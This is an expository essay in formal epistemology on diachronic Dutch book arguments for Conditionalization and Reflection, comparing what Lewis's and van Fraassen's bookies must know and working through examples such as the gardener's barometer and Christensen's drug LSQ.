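# Diachronic Dutch books and polynomial-time traders: what an exploiter must know to enforce trust in one's future beliefs

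## Credences, fair bets and trust in one's later beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers use Dutch books to test degrees of belief. The argument is that if someone's degrees of belief would lead her to accept a Dutch book, something is wrong with them. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti, who built a theory of probability on it in the 1930s. In their version, the person makes all the bets at one time. A *diachronic* Dutch book spreads the bets over two or more times, so the person may learn something, or simply change her mind, between the first bet and the last.

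Philosophers have used diachronic Dutch books to argue for two rules about belief over time. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to new evidence. Reflection, which is much more controversial, is a rule about how far to trust one's later beliefs. The strength of either argument depends on what the person offering the bets knows.

### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). In *Why conditionalize?*, written as a course handout in 1972, Lewis (1999) measured credences by betting behaviour. Your credence in a claim is the price in dollars at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain would pay 70 cents for a rain ticket, gaining 30 cents if it rains and losing 70 if it doesn't. The bet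 is fair only in the sense that her expected gain, calculated from her own credence, is zero (0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0). Lewis also assumed that someone who accepts each of several bets will accept them all together.

The first example in Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* is Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. A bookie sells Alan a ticket on each claim at the price Alan considers fair (in dollars here, though Mahtani uses pounds).

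| | All whales are mammals | Not all whales are mammals |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket, price $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Second ticket, price $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total for Alan | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Alan pays $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out $1. This is a *synchronic* Dutch book, because the bookie can place both bets at once. If Alan's credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookie would have bought both tickets from him for 90 cents and collected the $1. Alan is safe only if the two credences add up to 1.

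The same trick works against anyone whose credences violate the axioms of probability, which require that no credence falls below 0, that tautologies get credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B when they cannot both be true. The converse matters just as much, because if nobody could avoid the risk of a sure loss, that risk would give nobody a reason to change their credences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no book of this kind exists against someone who obeys the axioms. The theorem holds only for a restricted set of bets, however. Someone whose credences obey the axioms at every moment can still lose for certain on bets made at different moments, which are the bets discussed below.

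For Lewis, the trouble with being open to a Dutch book is that one has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Alan values his two tickets at $1.10 when he prices them separately, though the pair is plainly worth exactly $1. The threat of loss shouldn't be taken too literally, since Alan can refuse to bet and few bookies of this sort exist. Hájek has pointed out that a kindly bookie could take the other side of every bet and give Alan a sure *gain*, so his credences seem to help him as much as they hurt him. This is a problem for the view that the loss itself is the fault. It does less harm to Lewis's reading, because Alan has two prices for the same dollar whichever side of the bets he takes.

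### Conditional bets and Conditionalization

The rules for belief over time need one more notion, the credence a person has in one claim on the supposition that another is true. Write P0 for an agent's credences now. Her conditional credence in A given B is

P0(A | B) = P0(A & B) / P0(B),

provided that P0(B) is above zero. This also has a betting counterpart. A conditional bet on A given B is a bet that becomes void unless B is true. If B turns out false, the buyer gets her money back.

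The ratio in the formula is the only price for a conditional bet that agrees with the agent's other prices. Another of Mahtani's characters, Fred, is a science student with a hypothesis H who is about to run an experiment that may yield a result E. He has credence 0.2 in E and credence 0.14 in H and E together, so his conditional credence in H given E is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7. Suppose he pays 70 cents for a $1 bet on H that is void unless E occurs. Two ordinary tickets would give him the same outcomes: one that pays $1 if H and E are both true, and one that refunds his 70 cents if E is false. By his own credences, the first ticket is worth 14 cents and the second 0.8 × 70 = 56 cents, which adds up to 70 cents. If he priced the conditional bet at anything else, he would, like Alan, have two prices for the same thing.

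All of this concerns Fred's opinions before the experiment, and it leaves open what he will think afterwards. Conditionalization closes the gap. Write P1 for the agent's credences at some stated later time. The rule is that if she learns exactly E in the meantime, then for every claim A

P1(A) = P0(A | E).

An agent who follows Conditionalization responds to new evidence E by adopting the credences she already had on the supposition of E, where E is everything she has learned. If Fred sees E and nothing else, he should move to credence 0.7 in H. In Mahtani's story he gets carried away and moves to 0.9, which violates Conditionalization. An agent's *update rule* is her disposition to move to particular new credences on each piece of evidence she might get. Fred's update rule differs from Conditionalization in its response to E.

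Lewis meant this to apply only to an idealized agent who never mistakes her evidence and has already thought of every hypothesis worth considering. People who do misread their evidence may do well to hedge, and people who later think of a good new hypothesis should shift some belief to it, even though neither change is conditionalizing.

### Reflection and the average of later credences

Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection in 1984. In the form that Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives it, with P0 and P1 as before, it reads

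P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r.

Here A is any claim and r is any number that the agent thinks her later credence in A might be. For example, her credence in rain now, on the supposition that she will have credence 0.9 in rain tomorrow, must be 0.9. She treats her later self as an expert, as she might treat a forecaster with an excellent record.

Conditionalization and Reflection both tie P0 to P1. Conditionalization governs what the agent does with evidence when it arrives, while Reflection constrains her opinion today of the credences she may have tomorrow. She can therefore violate Reflection today, whatever happens tomorrow.

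An agent who obeys Reflection also has, for each claim, a credence equal to the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The derivation takes two steps. By the axioms of probability, her credence in A is the sum, over every value r that her later credence might take, of

P0(P1(A) = r) × P0(A | P1(A) = r).

Reflection lets us replace the second factor by r, which leaves the sum of r × P0(P1(A) = r), her expected later credence. Suppose a patient waiting for a test result thinks that, once she has it, her credence that she has an infection is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2. Her credence today must then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The numbers come from Zollman and Dorst's *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024), which states Reflection as this averaging condition.

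The averaging condition is weaker than van Fraassen's principle. The patient could have credence 0.5 in infection on the supposition that she will end up at 0.6, and credence 0.3 on the supposition that she will end up at 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so today's credence matches her expected later one and the averaging condition holds. But she now thinks that her later self will overreact to the test in both directions, which van Fraassen's principle forbids. Both are *self-trust principles*, meaning principles that tie present credences to expected or supposed later ones, and it will matter which of them a given set of bets supports.

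Some agents fail even the weaker condition. Zollman and Dorst describe one who has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will find out and become certain of it, but if it lands tails, she will notice nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than her current 0.5. She can see in advance that her credence may rise but cannot fall, and it seems that she should do something about it.

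That feeling accounts for much of Reflection's appeal, and the appeal is fully justified if the patient is certain that she will read the result correctly and conditionalize on it. In that case, 0.6 and 0.2 are her present conditional credences in infection given a positive and a negative result, and the axioms already require her credence today to be their average. Trusting her later self therefore requires nothing beyond the axioms. The dispute is about people who lack this certainty.

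### The drug LSQ

In 1991 David Christensen argued against Reflection with an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you become certain today that you will have taken LSQ by tomorrow, and will therefore have credence 0.99 in F, the claim that you can fly. Reflection requires that P0(F | P1(F) = 0.99) = 0.99. Since you are already certain that P1(F) = 0.99, your credence in F should be 0.99 today, before you have taken the drug. This is terrible advice, because the fact that a drug will make you believe you can fly is no evidence that you can.

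The example works even if nobody takes the drug. As Briggs observes of this and similar cases, a credence above zero in the possibility is enough. Suppose a person thinks there is one chance in twenty that someone will slip LSQ into her coffee. Under the reflection principle, she should still have credence 0.99 that she can fly, on the supposition that she will later be 0.99 confident of it. On that supposition, most people would think it more likely that they had been drugged.

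Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book whose bets closely resemble the ones Lewis used for Conditionalization. Anyone who rejects Reflection because of LSQ therefore needs to explain what is wrong with van Fraassen's bets, ideally without finding the same fault in Lewis's. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) locates the fault in assumptions of infallibility. It argues that without them, an agent who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes faces no sure loss for violating Reflection, while an agent with any other update rule still faces one.

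### What the exploiter knows

Losing money to someone better informed does not show that a person is irrational. If a bookie has seen how a coin landed and she has not, he can sell her a losing ticket at 50 cents with no risk to himself, even though her credence of 0.5 is sensible. Writers on Dutch books therefore usually require that the bookie know no more than the agent does. This condition is hard to apply because every exploiter (whoever bets against the agent) needs to know *something* about her to choose the bets.

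The exploiter needs to know at least the agent's present credences. Mahtani pictures a bookie with a spreadsheet that lists every claim the agent has an opinion on, with her credence beside it. This knowledge can be enough to exploit an agent merely for being unsure of her own credences. Mahtani's Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. The bookie looks at the spreadsheet and buys from her, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if her credence is 0.75, so she is bound to lose 20 cents. Yet Charlotte seems no more irrational than someone who is unsure of her own blood group, and Mahtani concludes that something is wrong with the usual understanding of the Dutch book argument.

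An exploiter who bets with an agent at two times needs to know more than one who bets at a single time. He may know her update rule, and so can predict what she would believe after each possible piece of evidence. Or he may not know the rule and only see her later credence once she has it. An exploiter who knew in advance what her later credence would actually be would be far more dangerous, since he could profit from anyone whose credences change at all, even for excellent reasons.

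A bookie may also have more computing power than the agent, an advantage philosophers have discussed less. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to a mathematical statement that is a theorem will lose to any bookie who has the proof, though 0.5 may be a reasonable credence for a person who has no idea how to prove it. Zollman and Dorst argue that the bookie should share the agent's limits as well as her evidence. If she cannot solve NP-hard problems (for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow), losing to a bookie who can is little evidence that she is irrational. The theory of logical induction, which deals with credences in unproved mathematical statements, sets such a limit by considering only exploiters whose trading strategies a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

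An exploiter that knows more or computes faster can take money from more kinds of agent, but its winnings are also easier to attribute to those advantages. Which self-trust principle, if any, must an agent obey to be safe from each kind of exploiter?

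## Lewis's bookie, who knows how the agent will update

When Lewis taught the betting argument for Conditionalization in 1972, he thought it was well known, but he couldn't find it in print and had to reconstruct it. Paul Teller published it the following year and credited Lewis. The argument shows how a bookie can take money from anyone whose update rule differs from Conditionalization. The bookie has to know how the agent will update on evidence that neither of them has seen yet, which limits what the argument can prove.

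### Selling at 80 cents and buying back at 60

A gardener will check her barometer this evening. Let E be the claim that it will have fallen, and A the claim that it will rain tomorrow. This morning her credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in A given E is 0.8, so her credence in A and E together is 0.4. If she sees that the barometer has fallen, Conditionalization requires her to set her credence in A to 0.8, but her update rule would set it to 0.6.

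Lewis's plan for exploiting her has three steps.

1. In the morning, the bookie sells her a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true, and another that pays 80 cents if E is false. By her credences each ticket is worth 40 cents, so she pays 80 cents in all.
2. The bookie waits until evening to find out whether E is true.
3. If E is true, he buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If E is false, he does nothing.

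The table shows the gardener's gains and losses, along with a further "side ticket" that is not part of Lewis's plan.

| | E true, rain | E true, no rain | E false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A and E, bought for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| 80-cent ticket on not-E, bought for $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Rain ticket, sold in the evening for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no sale |
| Total from Lewis's plan | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0 |
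| Side ticket paying 20 cents if E, bought for $0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total with the side ticket | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The two morning tickets add up to a conditional bet on rain given E, for which the gardener pays 80 cents. If the barometer falls, that bet turns into a plain rain ticket, and she sells an identical ticket for 60 cents. Whatever one ticket then pays her, she owes on the other, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If her rule instead raised her probability of rain above 0.8, the bookie would reverse every transaction, buying from her in the morning and selling to her in the evening.

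Lewis's plan leaves her a chance of breaking even. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) removes that chance with the side ticket, which spreads the loss evenly over all the outcomes. If the credence her rule gives differs from her conditional credence by δ, she is certain to lose δ × P0(E), which here is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This loss is small when E is improbable, but Lewis assumed that she would accept any multiple of an acceptable bet, so the bookie can raise the stakes as far as he likes.

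### Why the bookie may see only what the agent sees

Lewis wrote that the bookie needs "as much knowledge as you, but no more" to carry out the second step. The bookie has to find out whether the barometer has fallen, but by evening the gardener knows that too.

A better-informed bookie could exploit even people who conditionalize perfectly. Suppose the gardener does move her credence in rain to 0.8 when she sees the barometer fall. Let D be the claim that the barometer falls because a storm front is approaching, and suppose her credence in rain given D is 0.95. She can't learn whether D is true, but the bookie has a satellite picture. In the morning he sells her a conditional bet on rain given D for 95 cents. If the picture shows a front, he buys a rain ticket from her in the evening for 80 cents, and she loses 15 cents whether or not it rains. Lewis said of cases like this that the bookie's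 success "proves nothing derogatory about your rationality". The same strategy works for any claim more specific than what she learns, so if it counted against her, it would count against everyone who is not omniscient.

A claim less specific than her evidence causes a different problem. If the bookie bases his bets on whether the barometer *moves*, he can't tell what price she will quote when it does, because her price after a fall will differ from her price after a rise. He has to treat the two cases separately, which means basing his bets on the evidence she actually gets. So Lewis's bets require her to conditionalize on everything she has learned and nothing else. Teller's article had left some readers unsure why she should conditionalize on exactly that, which was one of Lewis's reasons for publishing his handout after all.

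### Who is safe from the bookie

The argument would be worthless if conditionalizers could lose for certain in the same way. Skyrms proved in 1987 that they can't, provided that their credences obey the axioms and that they might observe only finitely many things, each with a credence above zero. In his 1993 paper he sketches the reasoning, which reduces bets at two times to bets at one. If the gardener will trade rain tickets at 80 cents after a fall, the bookie can replace any bet he would make with her that evening with a conditional bet in the morning at the same 80 cents. Each conditional bet is a pair of ordinary tickets at her morning prices. Every strategy that uses both times therefore has the same payoffs as some set of morning bets, and no set of fair bets made at one time guarantees a loss to someone who obeys the axioms.

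The proof also requires that the things the agent might learn exclude one another, as "the barometer has fallen" and "the barometer has not fallen" do. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows that without this condition even Conditionalization leads to a sure loss. In his example, a woman is about to enter a room containing an object that is either green or blue, and either a sphere or a cube. She knows that it isn't a blue cube. If the room is lit, she will see the object's colour but not its shape, and if it is dark, she will feel its shape. A truthful friend tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere.

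Suppose she now gives credence 1/3 each to a green cube, a green sphere and a blue sphere, the remaining possibilities. If she conditionalizes, learning that it is green rules out the blue sphere, and learning that it is a sphere rules out the green cube. Either way, her credence in a green sphere rises to 1/2. A bookie can buy a green-sphere ticket from her beforehand for 33 cents and sell her one afterwards for 50. She is certain to lose 17 cents, and the bookie doesn't need to know which of the two things she learned. Gallow also shows that infinitely many other update rules would have kept her safe.

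Lewis could answer this, because he required the possible pieces of evidence to describe the agent's experience "in full detail". An agent with such evidence would learn that the object is green and that she has seen its colour but not felt its shape, which rules out the other case. Suppose she thinks that, with a green sphere in the room, she was equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Her credence that she would learn "green" was then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, where the 1/6 comes from the green sphere. Conditionalizing on the fuller evidence leaves her credence in the green sphere at (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, where it started, and the bookie's profit disappears.

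Gallow replies that people rarely learn so much. Someone who glances at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that there are 1,157 stars in view, and it would be irrational for her to become certain of that number without counting, even if it happened to be right. He also gives an argument that does not depend on how detailed experience is. Two more people have the same credences about the object, but one knows she will learn its colour and the other knows she will learn its shape. Lewis's bets require the first to conditionalize if she learns "green" and the second to conditionalize if she learns "sphere". If the right response to evidence depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence, then the woman with the mixed message must respond to each piece of evidence as they do, and she loses 17 cents by doing so.

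To resolve the conflict, we could restrict Conditionalization to cases where the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another or, like Christensen, deny that openness to a diachronic Dutch book is always a sign of irrationality. Under the restriction, the argument still applies to the gardener's case but covers much less of ordinary learning than Lewis supposed.

### Seeing the bookie coming

The gardener knows her own update rule, so it is hard to see why she would buy the morning tickets. Maher (1992) raised this objection in *Diachronic Rationality* and credited it to Isaac Levi. His target was the Dutch book for Reflection, but the objection also applies to Lewis's bets. If the gardener looks ahead, she sees that buying the three morning tickets will leave her 10 cents poorer in every outcome. She declines them because doing so seems to cost nothing.

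Maher argues that someone can refuse a bet at her own price and still have the credence that the price expresses. He gives the example of a person with credence 0.5 in rain who turns down a bet at even odds because he would owe tax on his winnings and couldn't deduct his losses. He is right to refuse, and his credence is still 0.5. The evening sale gives the gardener a similar reason to refuse the morning bets. Keeping her unsure whether he will come back in the evening doesn't help the bookie either. She might then take the morning bets, but she would be risking a loss rather than accepting a certain one. Maher compares this to walking past the house of a neighbour who could shoot you, which is not irrational.

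Skyrms answered that even if she declines, the bookie can still turn up in the evening and, if the barometer has fallen, offer her 60 cents for a rain ticket. She will accept, because that will be her price by then. In the morning, she considers this a bad sale, because she thinks a rain ticket will be worth 80 cents if the barometer falls. Her expected loss from declining is therefore 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents, the same as the loss from accepting. If the bookie also pays her a tiny premium on every transaction, she strictly prefers the sure loss, even though she foresees it, because accepting means three extra trades and so more premiums.

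Levi had also worried that a bookie's plan might include threats he would have no reason to carry out. Skyrms's bookie does have a reason. He can start the day with the gardener's credences and differ from her only by conditionalizing. After a fall, he values a rain ticket at 80 cents and can buy one for 60, whatever she did in the morning.

I think this reply succeeds against the claim that foresight protects her. She loses for certain if she accepts the morning bets, but declining them still leaves her with a gamble, in which she comes out 60 cents ahead if the barometer falls and it stays dry. She can't escape the evening sale by resolving in the morning never to bet, because Skyrms's set-up gives her no way to bind her later self. If she had one, Maher's objection would stand, but it wouldn't have troubled Lewis, who agreed that anyone who sees such a bookie coming can refuse to deal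 with him. Lewis objected to her having two opinions about the value of the same transaction, which she has whether or not she bets.

It is less clear what she ought to do about it. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will convince him that it is safe to sail towards them, though he now thinks it would be fatal. He could protect himself from Lewis's bookie by becoming certain today that the voyage is safe if he hears the song, so that his later change of mind would count as conditionalizing. Skyrms agrees with Maher that Ulysses need not do this, and that rationality does not require coherence in every case. The bets reveal a mismatch between P0(A | E) and the credence that the agent will adopt on learning E, but they don't show which of the two she should change.

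### An agent who has not decided what she will think

The bookie's plan and the gardener's foresight both depend on knowing that she will move to 0.6. Lewis reports that D. Kaplan, then a student at Princeton, and Gilbert Harman raised an objection on this point. The bookie has to know before the first trade whether her later credence will be lower or higher than her conditional credence.

Suppose the bookie expects the gardener's probability of rain to move to 0.6 and sells her the two morning tickets, but the falling barometer moves it to 0.9. A rain ticket now costs him 90 cents. If he buys one as planned, she has bought at 80 cents and sold at 90, so she gains 10 cents whether or not it rains. If he doesn't buy, he has sold her an ordinary conditional bet, on which he loses 20 cents if it rains. If he goes through with the plan, she also gains 10 cents on the side ticket and finishes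 20 cents ahead.

To guarantee that she loses in every outcome, the bookie needs some idea of the size of her mistake as well as its direction, because a side ticket that pays too much when E is true could more than make up for what she loses on the other bets. For example, a side ticket paying 50 cents if E would cost her 25 cents and leave her 5 cents ahead after a fall, even if she did move to 0.6.

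Losing bets are easy to find in hindsight. Gallow describes an agent who buys a ticket on a claim for 60 cents, gets evidence against it, and then buys a ticket on its negation for 60 cents. She has paid $1.20 for tickets that will pay $1 in total. She has done nothing wrong, because the evidence might have gone the other way, and then she wouldn't have bought the second ticket. Losing bets count as a Dutch book only if they follow a strategy that a bookie could have settled on beforehand without knowing more than the agent did. The bookie has no such strategy against an agent who picks her new credences at random.

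Lewis granted that an agent's losses to a bookie who knows more than she does about her future beliefs don't show that she is irrational. He replied that an agent who can't tell how a given experience would change her beliefs is irrational anyway, in "a different kind" of way. But he gave no separate argument for this, and his complaint about the original gardener doesn't apply to such an agent. That gardener values a conditional bet on rain at 80 cents while planning to sell the same bet for 60. A gardener who hasn't decided what she would sell it for in the evening has only the 80-cent price.

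Van Fraassen used this gap in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where he accepted the bets themselves and turned them against a rule he disliked. His character Peter is about to toss a die of unknown bias. Peter gives equal credence to ten hypotheses, on which the chance of an ace is 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 1. His credence in a fifth ace, given four in a row, is about 0.87. A travelling preacher persuades him to give extra credence to hypotheses that explain the results well, so that after four aces he would go to 0.9 instead. A friend then sells him three bets for $1,371.72. The largest pays $10,000 if the first four tosses are aces and the fifth is not. If the first four tosses are not all aces, the friend pays Peter $1,300. If they are, the friend pays him $300 and buys back the largest bet for $1,000, which is Peter's new price. Peter loses $71.72 either way, and he could have worked this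 out before the first toss.

Van Fraassen concluded only that if we commit ourselves in advance to a rule for changing our opinions, the rule must be Conditionalization. He saw no reason why a rational person should make that commitment. She might say that she can imagine all the experiences she may have, doesn't yet know what she will conclude from each, and trusts herself to decide sensibly when the time comes. We can't object that someone who expected to be rational would expect to follow a rule, because whether rationality involves following rules is the point in dispute.

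Skyrms, a leading defender of the bets, agreed. In his statement of the theorem the agent's rule is "public knowledge", and he wrote that the proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule". The bookie tests her present prices together with her rule. Her present and later credences can't be faulted on their own if both obey the axioms. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking had already pointed out in 1967 that whatever new credences an agent chooses after learning something, no bets at the new prices will amount to a Dutch book if those credences obey the axioms.

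*A Note on Deterministic Updating and van Fraassen's symmetry argument for Conditionalization* (2020) finds the assumption of a fixed plan outside betting arguments too, in a defence of conditionalization that appeals to symmetry. On this assumption, a plan must name a single new set of credences for each piece of evidence, so "If I learn E, I'll adopt one of these three" doesn't count as a plan.

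Lewis could say that his subject is a superhuman reasoner who has already thought everything through and so has nothing left to decide. It is reasonable to build a settled update rule into the theorem's idealization in this way, but the theorem then doesn't show that ordinary people are irrational when they wait to see the evidence before making up their minds. Van Fraassen seems to me more persuasive on this point.

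The difference matters for Reflection. If the gardener has a rule and is sure she will follow it, Lewis's bookie can force her to plan on conditionalizing, and Reflection then follows, as it did for the patient awaiting her test result. Now suppose she is undecided. She thinks that if the barometer falls, her credence in rain is equally likely to end up at 0.6 or 0.9, for reasons unrelated to the weather, and that it will end up at neither figure if the barometer doesn't fall. Conditional on her being at 0.6 tonight, her present credence in rain is still 0.8, so she violates Reflection. If the barometer falls, Lewis's bookie will either take 20 cents from her or lose 10. Her expected loss in that case is 5 cents, but she isn't certain to lose. To guarantee a loss, a bookie would have to bet with her this morning on what her credence will be tonight.

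## Van Fraassen's bookie, who reads the agent's later credence

The undecided gardener was safe from Lewis's bookie because he couldn't tell in advance where her credence in rain would end up. The bookie whom van Fraassen used in 1984 to argue for Reflection doesn't need to know this in advance. He bets with her in the morning on what her evening credence will be, then comes back in the evening to find out. In the morning she gives credence 0.25 to ending the day at 0.6, and on that supposition her credence in rain is still 0.8. So he sells her, for 80 cents, a $1 rain ticket that is refunded unless her evening credence is 0.6. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a side ticket that pays 20 cents if her evening credence is 0.6. If it is, he buys a plain $1 rain ticket from her for 60 cents. She loses 5 cents whatever her evening credence is and whether or not it rains.

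### A two-dollar loss on Sunday's weather

Christensen, who invented the drug LSQ, gave an example that makes the sums easy to follow. Suppose it is Friday, and the claim is that it will rain on Sunday. The agent thinks she may have credence 0.5 in rain tomorrow, but on the supposition that she does, her credence today is only 0.25. Perhaps she knows that she gets gloomy about the weather when she is tired. In the usual notation,

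P0(rain | P1(rain) = 0.5) = 0.25 and P0(P1(rain) = 0.5) = 0.2.

Reflection requires the first of these figures to be 0.5. The bookie takes advantage of the gap with three bets.

1. Today he buys from her, for $10, a ticket that pays $40 if it rains and is void unless her credence tomorrow is 0.5.
2. Today he also sells her, for $2, a side ticket that pays $10 if her credence tomorrow is 0.5.
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.5, he sells her, for $20, a plain ticket that pays $40 if it rains. Otherwise he does nothing.

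Each price is fair by her credences at the time (0.25 × 40 = 10, 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.5 × 40 = 20). The last row of the table shows what happens if the bookie makes a mistake.

| | Credence 0.5 tomorrow, rain | Credence 0.5 tomorrow, dry | Any other credence tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, sold for $10 | −$30 | +$10 | $0 |
| Side ticket, bought for $2 | +$8 | +$8 | −$2 |
| Plain ticket, bought tomorrow for $20 | +$20 | −$20 | no sale |
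| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Total if the bookie misses a credence of 0.5 | −$22 | +$18 | −$2 |

If her credence reaches 0.5, she has sold a rain ticket for $10 and bought an identical one for $20. The side ticket gives her back $8 of that $10 loss. If her credence takes any other value, she loses the $2 she paid for the side ticket.

The general form works for any claim A and any later credence r that she thinks possible. Let Q be the claim that P1(A) = r, and let s be P0(A | Q). Suppose that s is less than r. For $1 tickets, she sells the conditional ticket for s, buys a side ticket paying r − s if Q is true, and, if Q is true, buys the plain ticket for r. The side ticket costs her (r − s) × P0(Q). If Q is true, the payments on the two A tickets cancel, and her total is

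s − r + (r − s) − (r − s) × P0(Q) = −(r − s) × P0(Q).

If Q is false, she loses the same amount, which is the price of the side ticket. If s is greater than r, she buys the conditional ticket and sells the plain one, and the side ticket pays s − r. In the rain example the loss is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 cents on the dollar, so she loses $2 on a $40 ticket. Skyrms gave the same formula for Lewis's bets, with the evidence in place of the claim about the agent's own later credence.

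The two bookies need different information, however. Today, van Fraassen's needs to know two of the agent's credences, s and P0(Q). Tomorrow, he needs to know whether her credence in rain is then 0.5. He does not need to predict anything, or to know how she responds to evidence or even whether she has an update rule. He seems to respect the rule that a bookie should know no more than the agent, so long as she can also tell what her credence is.

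### When the bookie misreads her

Michael Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects to the third bet. The bookie has to make it if and only if her later credence is 0.5, so the argument assumes that he learns that credence without error. Rescorla calls this the credal access assumption. Suppose her credence is 0.5, but the bookie thinks it isn't and doesn't offer the bet. She has then sold the conditional ticket without buying the plain one. If it stays dry, she keeps the $10 and makes $8 on the side ticket, finishing $18 ahead. People do misjudge what others believe, so the bets don't guarantee her a loss.

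How much does the bookie's fallibility protect her? The following calculation is not in Rescorla's paper. Suppose the bookie misses a later credence of 0.5 with probability ε, that his misses have nothing to do with the weather, and that he never makes the opposite mistake. Today's two bets are fair by her present credences, so they add nothing to her expected loss. All of it comes from the plain ticket, for which she will pay $20 tomorrow. On the supposition that her credence will be 0.5, she now values that ticket at 0.25 × 40 = $10, so she expects the purchase to cost her $10. She gives credence 0.2 to being at 0.5, and he then makes the sale with probability 1 − ε. Her expected loss is therefore

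10 × 0.2 × (1 − ε) = $2(1 − ε).

With ε at 0.01, she expects to lose $1.98 instead of $2. Her credence that she will finish $18 ahead is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0015. Any ε above zero removes the guarantee of a loss, but here the expected loss hardly changes.

The opposite mistake would complicate the calculation. If her later credence is 0.7 and he thinks it is 0.5, he will sell her the plain ticket for $20 when she would have paid $28. She will then be $18 ahead if it rains and $22 behind if it doesn't. A bookie who makes many mistakes of this kind could lose money on average, whether the average is calculated with her present credences or his own.

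If the argument for Reflection depends on a *sure* loss, Rescorla's objection defeats it as soon as one misreading is possible. Lewis's reason for caring about Dutch books doesn't depend on certainty. Whether or not the bookie reads her credence correctly, the agent in the rain example prices a rain ticket at $10 today and thinks she may price it at $20 tomorrow. But we can't treat her expected loss as a sign of irrationality without begging the question against Christensen. Anyone who thinks that someone may drug her reasonably expects to make some bad bets afterwards.

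### Whether the agent can read herself

Van Fraassen could reply that the bookie has no unfair advantage, because the agent will surely know her own credence by tomorrow, and a bookie may know whatever she knows. Rescorla argues that she may not know it. A defence lawyer may have a high credence that his client is guilty while having convinced himself that it is low. Someone may trust a brain scanner that normally reports her credences accurately on a day when it is wrong. And nobody can tell by introspection whether her credence is exactly 0.5 or smaller by one part in a hundred trillion. Since Reflection is a principle about how beliefs should relate to beliefs about beliefs, Rescorla thinks an argument for it should not start from a false account of that relation.

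The bookie could replace "her credence is 0.5" in the bets with "her credence is between 0.49 and 0.51". Very small errors would then matter only at the edges of that range, but this wouldn't help him with the lawyer, whose error is large.

Some philosophers have tried to show that poor introspection is itself irrational. If it were, the agent would be open to one book or another. In 1973 Uchii described a bet against a person who is certain that her credence in a claim is r when it isn't. She accepts a bet that it is r, and she loses. The bet closely resembles the one that cost Mahtani's Charlotte 20 cents. Rescorla, following Sherrilyn Roush, answers that the loss looks guaranteed only because Uchii holds fixed the fact they are betting on. If a fair coin has already landed tails and I sell you a ticket on heads, you will lose, but you haven't accepted a sure loss, since the coin might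 have landed heads. Likewise, the person's credence might have been r.

In 1987 Jordan Howard Sobel proposed moving both dates in van Fraassen's three bets to today, so that a bookie could try them against someone who doubts her *present* credence. Roush has an example in which such doubt is reasonable. A witness to a crime is very confident that John did it, but she has good evidence that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. On the supposition that her credence in John's guilt is 0.95, she may well think his guilt less than 0.95 likely. Sobel's bets fail in the same way as van Fraassen's if the bookie misjudges the agent's credence.

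### Bets that survive a shared mistake

If the possibility of error undermines the argument for Reflection, it might also undermine the argument for Conditionalization. Lewis assumed that the gardener and the bookie both learn whether the barometer has fallen. Suppose instead that it hasn't, but both misread it and become certain that it has. The gardener's morning tickets, including the side ticket, leave her 10 cents down. In the evening the bookie buys a rain ticket from her for 60 cents. If it stays dry, she keeps the money and finishes 50 cents ahead.

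Rescorla therefore distinguishes two kinds of book. A *factive* book causes a loss whenever the agent and the bookie become certain of something true. A *non-factive* book causes a loss even when they both become certain of the same false thing. Lewis's book is only factive, but a small change to the evening bet makes the book non-factive. The bookie offers the gardener 60 cents for a rain ticket that is void unless the barometer has in fact fallen, and he makes this offer whatever the two of them have come to believe.

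She always accepts. If she is certain that the barometer has fallen, 60 cents is her price, and if she is certain that it hasn't, she expects the bet to be void and doesn't object. If it has in fact fallen, she has lost 20 cents by buying a conditional ticket for 80 cents and selling the same one for 60, and the side ticket makes up half of that loss. If it hasn't, both conditional bets are void and she loses the 10 cents she paid for the side ticket, so she is 10 cents poorer in every case. The bookie needs only her morning credences and her update rule, so he no longer has to look at the barometer.

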